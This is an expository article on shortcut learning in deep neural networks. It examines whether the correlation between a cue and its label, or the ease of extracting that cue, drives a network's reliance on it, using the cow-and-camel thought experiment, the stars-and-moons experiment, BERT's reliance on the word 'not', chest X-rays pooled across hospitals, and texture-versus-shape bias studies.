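# Correlation between cues and labels as a cause of shortcut learning in deep networks

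## Cues, labels and correlation

Shortcut learning is a common failure of deep neural networks. A network trained on labelled examples learns a rule that works on similar data but fails elsewhere, because the rule depends on something that merely accompanied the right answer in those examples. The usual reference is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 review by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. The usual explanation is that networks pick up whatever correlates most strongly with the label.

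### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". In supervised training, people supply the correct labels in advance. The network's many internal numbers, called parameters, start out more or less arbitrary, so its first answers are poor. A loss function scores each answer against the supplied label, and an optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. After many steps, the outputs match most of the labels.

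For n training examples, with inputs x, labels y and a network f, the optimiser is trying to shrink

training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This formula includes inputs, labels and outputs, but not the reason for an output. If two properties of a photograph would both lead to the answer "cow", the formula has the same value whichever one the network uses.

A cue is anything about the input, such as colour, shape or background, that a model could use to predict the label. Many papers call this a "feature" instead. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, require a task-relevant feature to take exactly as many values as there are classes. "Grass or no grass" has two values, so it qualifies when the task is to tell two animals apart. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, treat a cue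 as a way of assigning labels to inputs, which makes it much the same as a task. The colour cue, for example, is the task of sorting inputs by colour. The intended cue is the one the designers want the model to use.

Low training error proves little, since a large enough network can fit even randomly assigned labels. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples and measure the error on those. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, states that this practice assumes training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. A test that meets this assumption is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses examples from a different distribution, such as ones with other locations, cameras or backgrounds. According to the textbook, a good i.i.d. score implies nothing about performance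 on such examples without a further assumption about how the two distributions relate.

A shortcut is a decision rule that passes i.i.d. tests but fails when conditions change. Researchers have not settled on this definition. Li and colleagues count two others in current use. One calls a feature a shortcut when its link to the label is not causal, and the other when tiny adversarial changes to the input can overturn it. The test-based definition suits experiments best, because anyone with the right test set can check whether a rule meets it.

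### Five hundred cows and five hundred camels

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe the standard thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". To use invented numbers, suppose the training set holds 1,000 photographs, divided as follows.

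| | Grass | No grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Camel | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The rule "grass means cow, no grass means camel" correctly labels 450 cows and 450 camels, or 900 of 1,000 photographs. This share is the cue's predictivity, ρ, so here ρ = 0.9.

Correlation strength expresses the same relationship on another scale. If we code grass as +1 and its absence as −1, and cow as +1 and camel as −1, the product of the two codes is +1 in the 900 photographs where cue and label agree and −1 in the 100 where they disagree. The average product is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. Because half the photographs show grass and half show cows, both codes have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so this average is the correlation coefficient. In general, it equals ρ − (1 − ρ), or 2ρ − 1, which is 0 for a cue that is right half the time and 1 for a cue that is always right.

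The accuracy of a rule based on a cue also depends on the balance of classes. If the set held 900 photographs of cows and 100 of camels, all showing grass, the rule "grass means cow" would be right 90% of the time, even though grass would not help distinguish the two animals.

An i.i.d. test set of 1,000 new photographs, collected in the same way, will contain about 900 in which background and animal agree, so the grass rule will score 90%, give or take a percentage point. That score does not reveal a problem. But the rule labels every cow photographed on a sandy beach "camel" because the picture contains no grass, so its accuracy on beach cows is zero.

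The grass rule's accuracy on any test set equals the predictivity of grass in that set, so it depends on the photographs as much as on the rule. Pasting the animals onto random backgrounds lowers the accuracy from the original 90% to 50%. Swapping the backgrounds, so that nine in ten cows stand in the desert and nine in ten camels stand on grass, lowers it to 10%.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that ordinary practice hides how the link between a cue and a label varies from place to place. Cows might stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. If two equally large collections are pooled, with camels mirroring the cows, grass has a predictivity of 0.85 throughout, and the variation is no longer visible. That variation was the best available sign that the link could not be trusted. Developers routinely shuffle their data before splitting it into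 training and test sets, which makes the test i.i.d. and removes that evidence.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its five most confident labels for a cow by the sea included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no animal. A few pictures only illustrate the problem, but the researchers also compared error rates at familiar and new sites, using wildlife cameras fixed at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten sites. It misclassified 19.06% of other photographs from those sites and 41.04% of photographs from new sites in the same region, with the same species.

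Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered the error to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the error at new sites was still more than double. The classifier had therefore probably learned something besides the wide background. Light and camera angle also differ between sites, and some of those differences remain after cropping. Failure on an o.o.d. test doesn't by itself identify the cue a classifier used.

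### Reliance

Reliance is how much a trained model's outputs depend on a cue. Researchers measure it by changing or removing the cue and observing how the outputs change.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a precise measure of a model's reliance on a variable. They scramble the variable across the data, which preserves its overall frequencies but removes all connection with the label. They then divide the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The grass rule errs on 10% of the original photographs. When each photograph gets the grass status of another picked at random, the rule errs on 50%, so its reliance on grass is 5. A rule based on the hump also errs on 10% of the original photographs, because some camels face the camera. Scrambling the grass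 doesn't affect this rule, so its reliance on grass is 1.

The two rules have the same accuracy. Fisher and colleagues study the general case, in which many models can fit the same data almost equally well while depending on quite different information. A test score therefore cannot show which cue a model uses unless the test includes examples where the cues predict different labels.

A cue-conflict test presents inputs in which two cues point to different labels. A photograph of a cow on a beach is a natural example, because the animal's shape points to "cow" while the missing grass points away from it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) prefer to suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They point out that the two methods can disagree. A model may follow a cue in a conflict test because that cue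 is more conspicuous in the image, yet depend heavily on another cue in ordinary photographs.

In some data, the best possible classifier would use both the intended and the unintended cue, so relying on the unintended one is not always a statistical mistake. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore define bias as the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

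### The standard account and its rivals

According to the standard account, training tends to produce a network that relies more on the cues that are more strongly correlated with the label. Scimeca and colleagues list this correlation among the known influences on cue choice and cite the 2020 review by Geirhos and colleagues for it, as many papers do.

Other things could produce the same preference.

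- Ease of extraction: a network may come to rely on a cue because it can compute that cue readily from the raw input, even where another cue predicts the label better (Hermann and colleagues call this "availability").
- Dominant classes: because training minimises average loss, small groups add little to the total, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and a cue that serves the largest group can win on that ground alone.
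- Architecture, loss and optimiser: these choices make some solutions easier to reach than others whatever the data, and Li and colleagues found, for instance, that training on smaller batches of examples reduced a network's bias towards the colour of handwritten digits.

Suppose a cow classifier relies on grass, and grass has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. These facts alone do not show that the classifier relies on grass because of the correlation. A cue unrelated to the label cannot lower the loss on fresh data, so any network that performs well must use cues that correlate with the label, whichever of the explanations above is correct. The standard account is that networks favor more correlated cues over less correlated ones, and this cannot be tested by measuring the correlation of only one cue.

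The cow example fits poorly with the explanation it usually illustrates, that correlation between cues and labels causes shortcut learning. The photographs are labeled by animal, so the features that distinguish cows appear in all 500 cow photographs and none of the 500 camel photographs. This intended cue therefore has a correlation of 1 with the label, compared with 0.8 for grass. A network that ranked cues by correlation alone would ignore the grass.

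A defender of the standard account could reply that the network receives pixels, in which the animal may be distant or half hidden behind a fence. Any particular visible sign of the animal, such as a hump or a pair of horns, may therefore have a predictivity below 0.9, in which case grass is the strongest cue available. That could well be true of some datasets. But this reply depends on which signs a network can extract from the image, so it relies on ease of extraction as well as correlation, while the standard account was supposed to rely on correlation alone.

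An experimenter can test whether correlation strength and ease of detection each affect a network's reliance on a cue by changing one and holding the other fixed. Cutting the number of cows on grass from 450 to 300 and raising the number of camels on grass to 200 lowers the correlation between grass and the label from 0.8 to 0.2. If reliance on grass also falls, correlation strength matters. The experimenter can then restore the original numbers and make the grass harder to detect, by fading it or confining it to a corner. If reliance falls again, ease of detection matters as well. Another test, used by Scimeca and colleagues, is to give two cues the same correlation with the label and see whether the network still prefers one.

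These experiments answer different questions. Correlation with the label may well increase a network's reliance on a given cue without determining which of several cues it relies on most. Imprecise writers on shortcuts often conflate increasing reliance on a cue with making that cue dominant.

A cue's correlation with the label and its availability to the network are also harder to separate in a trained network than in principle. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability to a network rose with its correlation with the true label. An experimenter who increases the correlation may therefore also increase the measured availability. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a mathematical study of a small network, says that the effects of a cue's relative complexity and correlation strength remain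 unclear.

### Two senses of "fair"

The word "fair" turns up in this literature with two unrelated meanings, sometimes within a single paper.

Scimeca and colleagues use "fair conditions" to mean that every cue under study correlates equally with the label. They also give each cue the same number of categories. These controls do not make the cues equally easy to extract, so a cue that the network can compute more easily keeps its advantage. Such experiments are designed partly to reveal this difference.

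*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes one way to understand fairness in decisions about people, as the absence of discrimination, meaning "wrongful consideration on the basis of group membership". It reduces the many formal definitions of fairness to three mutually exclusive ones and holds that none of them is enough to claim conclusively that a system is fair. Discussions of shortcuts mostly rely on the narrower idea that a decision should not depend on a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as ethnicity, gender or age. Hashimoto and colleagues instead use unfairness to mean high overall accuracy with low accuracy for a minority, as when a speech recogniser fails people with an uncommon accent. A system can be unfair in this sense without using anyone's ethnicity as a cue.

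The two senses of fairness can conflict. In a hiring dataset, gender and a skills test might each predict the past decision 90% of the time. The dataset treats the two cues equally, but a network trained on it may learn to select by gender. To prevent that, an employer could deliberately make the dataset unfair to the gender cue by rebalancing the examples until gender predicts the decision only half the time, while the skills test still predicts it 90% of the time.

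## What Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues published their review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a "perspective", a format more for arguing a view than for reporting new results. They argued that many familiar failures of deep networks, from misread X-rays to biased hiring software, are symptoms of a single problem. Most of the review defines that problem, proposes causes and collects cases from other papers. It also includes one small experiment of their own, on pictures of stars and moons.

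Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts are easier to learn. They never state that networks favour the cue with the strongest correlation, though others cite them for that claim. Their own experiment fits their explanation better than it fits that claim.

### Four levels of decision rule

A decision rule is any way of assigning labels to inputs. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into four levels by the tests they pass. The examples below come from the task of telling a star from a moon.

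| Level | Training set | I.i.d. test | O.o.d. test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" if any pixel is white |
| Overfitting solution | passes | fails | fails | look each picture up in a list of training pictures |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | go by location |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes | go by shape |

In this scheme, correlation is only a requirement for the last two levels. The scheme sorts rules by outcome and does not predict which of the rules that pass a network will learn.

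The line between a shortcut and the intended solution also depends on what people intend and which out-of-distribution test they choose. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer it from training data on which the shortcut also succeeds. In their pictures, stars are larger than moons, so a rule that counts white pixels passes a test that moves the shapes but fails one that resizes them.

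### Stars and moons

The training set held 4,000 pictures, each 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or the number of white pixels alone is enough to classify every training picture correctly, so each cue has a predictivity of 1 and a correlation of 1 with the label.

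Geirhos and colleagues first trained a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every pixel or every unit in the previous layer. It had three layers of 1,024 units. After five passes through the data, it classified every training picture correctly. On 2,000 test pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy was 51.0%, about what guessing would give.

This score rules out both shape and the number of white pixels as the rule the network learned. A network using either rule would have scored close to 100%, because moving a star changes neither its shape nor its size. Of the three rules, only location drops to chance on this test.

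Geirhos and colleagues don't work out why the network relies on location, but a likely reason is that a single weighted sum is enough. If every pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters has a weight of +1 and every other pixel has a weight of −1, the weights of the white pixels add up to a positive total for every training star and a negative total for every training moon. Counting white pixels is also a weighted sum, with all the weights equal, but it leaves a much narrower gap between the classes. If a star covered 1,000 pixels and a moon 800 (invented figures), the location sum would give +1,000 against −800, and the count would give 1,000 against 800. Shape is harder still for this kind of network because it has separate weights for every pixel, so what it learns about a star in one corner doesn't carry over to a star in another.

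They also trained a convolutional network on the same 4,000 pictures, with the same loss and optimiser. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, applying the same weights everywhere, and this one then averaged each filter's responses over all positions. It scored 100% on both the training pictures and the test pictures with shuffled locations.

The two networks had different architectures but were trained on the same data, and only one relied on location. Correlation alone cannot explain this difference, because all three cues were equally correlated with the labels in both runs.

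Geirhos and colleagues report one accuracy for each network and no repeated runs. They never varied the correlation, so their result does not show how much its strength matters when some cues are stronger than others. The convolutional network's perfect score also does not prove that it learned shape. It could have counted white pixels, because averaging over all positions makes them very easy to count and the shapes were the same sizes in the test pictures as in training.

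In a footnote, they add that a convolutional network could not take the location shortcut "by design". This is too strong as a general statement. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with one convolutional layer and one 5 × 5 filter to tell whether an identical patch was in the top left or the bottom right of a picture, and it did so perfectly. Near an edge, some of the filter's responses fall outside the picture and are lost, so it can respond to a patch at the top but not to the same patch at the bottom. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a deeper convolutional network to identify which cell of a grid contained a small photograph. It reached 100% accuracy on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells, even though it ended by averaging over all positions, as the stars-and-moons network did.

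The stars-and-moons network was probably too shallow to do this. Given its filter sizes and strides, each response in its last convolutional layer depends on a window 29 pixels wide, so for most positions on a 200-pixel canvas, no window contains both the shape and the border. Kayhan and van Gemert found a similar limit in a network with 33-pixel windows, which could not classify locations far from the edge. Elsewhere in the review, Geirhos and colleagues write more accurately that convolutions make location "harder" to use, since a convolutional network can still extract it.

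### Opportunity and ease

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two origins. The first is the dataset, which has to contain a shortcut opportunity, a way of solving the task other than the intended one. These opportunities often reflect real regularities, such as cows grazing on grass. Some are fine patterns that people can barely see. Collecting far more data seldom removes them, because the larger dataset tends to contain the same regularities.

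The other origin is how discriminative learning combines cues. Discriminative training rewards a model only for telling classes apart. If one cue separates cats from elephants in the training data, the model can minimize the loss without representing the rest of the animal. A generative model would have to account for the whole animal to produce realistic examples. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that classify by texture and largely ignore shape, and others whose answer depends on one predictive pixel.

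Correlation belongs to the dataset side of this account. It explains why an opportunity exists. To explain why a network takes a particular opportunity, they turn to inductive bias, which they divide into four components:

- Architecture: convolutions, for example, make location harder to use.
- Training data: most datasets contain shortcut opportunities, though developers can block particular ones by editing the data.
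- Loss function: cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and a modified loss can force the network to use all the available information.
- Optimisation: stochastic gradient descent favours simple functions, and a large learning rate favours simple patterns that many examples share, while a small one makes it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

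The review includes training data in inductive bias, which is a little odd, since the term usually means whatever a learner brings to the data. Its entry on data covers whether shortcut opportunities exist and whether developers can block them, and doesn't mention stronger correlations winning over weaker ones. A defender of the standard account could still argue that the strength of a correlation, as a property of the training data, could in principle be part of what makes a solution easy.

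Geirhos and colleagues group the four components under the "principle of least effort", a phrase they borrow from linguistics. Speakers tend to save effort, for example by shortening "airplane" to "plane". The effort a word takes depends on the anatomy of the mouth and the language a speaker already knows, as well as on the word's length. Geirhos and colleagues argue that what is easy for a network similarly depends on its architecture and training as well as on the cue. They conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem".

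Taken literally, that sentence can't be tested if the only sign that a solution was easy is that the network learned it. Testing the principle requires a measure of ease that doesn't depend on what the network ends up learning, such as one taken before training. Geirhos and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they list understanding what makes a solution easy as work still to be done. One possible measure is how well a linear readout can decode a cue from the untrained network. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks trained on two equally predictive image cues mostly came to represent the one that could be decoded better this way.

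The review also draws a parallel with animals. Rats once appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for odour. The review cites a personal communication for this story, so it is an illustration rather than data. Psychologists call the phenomenon unintended cue learning. An abstract from the same research group, *Unintended cue learning*, uses the same rats to suggest that networks fail for a similar reason.

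A second effect from animal research, called blocking, is more directly about correlation. An animal first learns that one cue, such as a flash of light, predicts food. The experimenter then adds a second cue that predicts the food equally well, and the animal sometimes fails to learn it because it has already learned the first. Geirhos and colleagues mention blocking only in a footnote, but it resembles what they describe in networks trained with cross-entropy, which can stop learning once they have a working predictor.

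### Cows, the word "not" and résumés

The review's cases are better known than its argument. Of the four that come up most often, only the pneumonia study varied the strength of the correlation between cue and label.

The three cow photographs that Beery and colleagues used to illustrate their introduction are the weakest evidence, because nobody outside the company that ran the recognition service knew what data it was trained on. It is plausible that cows and grass were correlated in that data, but this is an assumption.

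Beery and colleagues studied images from wildlife cameras. When they trained on a quarter, a half or all of the training images from each site, accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so more pictures of the same places hardly helped. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference. They estimated that a species needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the error rate at new sites that 500 examples gave at familiar ones. Each site also had its own mix of species, so the background carried information about the animal, but Beery and colleagues did not measure or vary how much.

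The second case concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested it on a dataset of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. The model has to pick the right warrant. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

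BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. It still reached 71% when Niven and Kao gave it only the warrants, without the claim or the reason, which should have made the task impossible. Some words in the warrants predicted the correct answer, and the strongest single cue was "not".

They measured this cue's coverage, which is the share of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains "not", and its productivity, which is the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. In the training set, coverage was 66% and productivity was 65%. A rule that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when both or neither contain it, would therefore be right on about 60% of training items (0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. In the test set, productivity was 52%, and the same rule would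 be right on between 51% and 52% of items.

Geirhos and colleagues write that detecting "not" was enough to perform above chance. That is true, but on the test set it was only barely above chance, so "not" by itself accounts for very little of BERT's 77%. The rest has to come from other cues, and Niven and Kao found many, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not".

To remove these cues, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the right one. Every word in the warrants then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53% at best on the new test and 50% on average. This is good evidence that BERT relied on cues in the warrants. They compared a test set that contains the correlation with one that doesn't, but did not vary the strength of the correlation across training sets.

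One of Niven and Kao's observations suggests that correlation alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on a cue. Among the items that were easy for each model, BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, although all three had learned from the same data, in which "not" was the strongest single-word cue. Niven and Kao take this to mean that BERT had learned when to use subtler combinations instead.

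The review takes its hiring example from a news report and overstates it. Dastin (2018) based the Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, on the accounts of five unnamed people who knew the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models to score job applicants, using ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to be neutral to those terms, but could not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways.

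Geirhos and colleagues write that gender was "such a strong predictor" that removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model always picked up gender in some other way, for instance from the names of colleges. Dastin, however, mentions no removal of names and gives no measure of how well gender predicted anything. He describes the college names as part of the original problem, not as something the models turned to after a fix.

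It is unclear whether the tool had learned a shortcut in the review's sense, which requires good performance on data like the training data. Dastin reported that it often recommended unqualified people and that its results looked almost random when Amazon closed the project. Gender was very probably correlated with past hiring, given who had applied, but nobody reported the size of the correlation or varied it.

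### The pneumonia cohorts

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers scored their neural networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

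A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two hospital systems apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

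Up to this point, the correlation in the study happened to be in the data, as in the other cases. Zech and colleagues then built five training cohorts in which they set the correlation themselves. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

The paper gives the rates and the AUCs, and the correlation between hospital and pneumonia can be calculated from the rates. For two groups of equal size, it is the difference between the two rates divided by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall rate.

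| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Correlation | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.18 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.22 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its AUC rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Zech and colleagues conclude that the better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the more the networks relied on it.

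The rise in performance at the training hospitals is well supported. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.71 in the cohorts with rates of 9% and 1%, and about 0.76 in the more extreme ones, so the hospital was a useful cue and the networks clearly used it. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana contributed only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the worst one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. Without a clear fall, the networks could have added knowledge of the hospital to an unchanged reading of the lungs, which would improve performance at the training hospitals and reduce it little elsewhere. The figures suggest but don't establish that the networks partly used the hospital in place of the lungs.

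The design holds ease of extraction roughly constant. The same hospitals, scanners and image formats supplied all five cohorts, so the hospital should have been about equally easy to recognise in each. It was also very easy to recognise. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Technicians at each site place a characteristic metal token in the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the source without it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in a typical image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

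This is evidence that a stronger correlation increases reliance on a cue, but it covers only one cue in one task, and correlation was not the only influence. When the pneumonia rate was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the correlation was the same whichever hospital had the higher rate, but the AUC on internal test data was 0.860 in one case and 0.807 in the other. The researchers did not include a competing cue whose correlation they also controlled, so the experiment cannot show that networks choose between cues by correlation.

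Geirhos and colleagues leave out the five cohorts, the part of the study most relevant to correlation strength, so anyone who knows the study only through their review would miss it. They do describe the metal token and the near-perfect recognition of hospitals, but they credit that recognition to the pneumonia classifier, when a separate network achieved it.

### What the citation supports

Scimeca and colleagues cite the review for the statement that "some cues have higher degrees of correlation with the target label". They mention this difference only because their own experiments remove it, and they don't claim that it is the only or main influence on a model's choice of cue.

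Even so, the review gives little support to the idea that models prefer such cues. It comes closest when it remarks that detecting grass becomes a successful strategy if "most" of the cows stand on it, and that gender was a strong predictor in Amazon's data. Neither remark compares a more correlated cue with a less correlated one, and the remark about Amazon goes beyond its source. In the review's only experiment, every cue was equally correlated with the labels.

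Other papers cite the review for points closer to its argument. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) cites it for the principle of least effort, which the 2023 paper explains as a tendency to rely on the most obvious features. Hermann and colleagues list it among works on how much shortcuts come from the statistics of the data and how much from inductive bias.

On a fair reading, correlation makes shortcuts possible, and ease of learning determines which one the network takes. The toy experiment illustrates both points, though one dataset and two networks are weak evidence for a general principle. Later writers also emphasize ease of learning. Li and colleagues list it as one of two characteristics that all current definitions of a shortcut share. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) takes it as established that networks rely on simple spurious features even when more informative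 but harder-to-learn features are present.

Correlation strength still matters. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models can learn a shortcut that is no easier than the relevant features. It also reports that they tend to do so when the relevant features are noisier, which can leave the shortcut more strongly correlated with the label in the data at hand. The pneumonia cohorts also suggest that correlation strength matters.

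Zech and colleagues are therefore a better source than the review for the claim that stronger correlation increases reliance on a cue. Neither the review nor the four cases support the bolder claim that networks rank cues by correlation and use the strongest. Testing that claim requires an experiment in which an easy cue is less correlated with the label than a harder cue is.

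## The texture and shape experiments

Two years before the review, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment that did change how well a cue predicts the label. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* compared two cues, an object's shape and its surface texture, in convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks mostly followed texture. When the researchers broke the link between texture and label in the training pictures, networks with the same architecture mostly followed shape.

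Many researchers still measure this preference with the test images from the 2018 study. Since 2025, several groups have argued that those images exaggerate it.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they used pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

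The researchers then merged pairs of photographs by style transfer, which uses a trained network to compare pictures. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture so that, as nearly as possible, the network's responses at each position match its responses to the object photograph, and the overall statistics of the responses, ignoring position, match those for the texture photograph. The result might be the outline of a cat covered in elephant skin.

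The researchers combined sixteen shapes with sixteen textures and made five pictures of each of the 256 combinations, or 1,280 in all. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category.

Each observer saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a patch of noise that limited further visual processing, and then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments, but only ten observers took the cue-conflict test under these neutral instructions.

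Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for the human observers, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, the four networks tested. Most later studies use ResNet-50, which has 50 layers.

Ten more people saw the same pictures with instructions to ignore the texture, and answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. Another ten, told to ignore the shape, still showed a substantial shape bias, so people apparently find shape hard to ignore even when they try.

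The shape bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on the images. It classified 11.7% of them by shape and 48.4% by texture, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. Its answers for the other 39.9% matched neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also point out that because the score is a ratio, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

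### Stylized-ImageNet

To test whether the preference came from the data, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, for example, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Because the painting is chosen at random, the new texture has a correlation of about zero with the label, while shape still predicts the label.

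A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The researchers started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet, so the new training reversed a texture preference that the network had already learned. They made the training pictures and the test images with different style-transfer methods, which makes it less likely that the network merely learned the quirks of one method.

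They used BagNets to check whether small patches of a picture were still enough to identify its class. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that classifies a 224-pixel-wide picture using only windows 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, without using their spatial arrangement. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
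|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0% | 10.0% |

On ordinary ImageNet, a network limited to 9-pixel windows gets 70%, where random guessing would get 0.5%. Local patterns therefore provide much of the information needed to classify ImageNet images. They are not enough on the stylised set, though the network with the largest windows still gets 48.9%. Stylisation probably leaves short pieces of contour intact, and a 33-pixel window is large enough to contain some.

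This experiment removed the correlation between texture and label while keeping the architecture and the labels the same, and the network then relied on shape instead of texture. This is good evidence that the correlation between cues and labels affects which cue a network uses, and that convolutional networks do not have to rely on texture.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the standard account, because any network that learns the task has to stop using a cue that is uncorrelated with the label. It compares a texture that predicts the label with one that doesn't, and tests no intermediate levels of correlation, so it cannot show whether a network would switch to shape when texture still predicted the label but shape predicted it somewhat better.

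To explain the original preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that ImageNet networks may be taking a "shortcut" and asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" They added that texture may be easier to classify than shape, but they did not argue that it predicts ImageNet labels better.

### What nobody has measured in ImageNet

Explaining the texture bias by correlation strength would require knowing how well texture and shape each predict the label in ordinary ImageNet. Nobody has set or measured either value.

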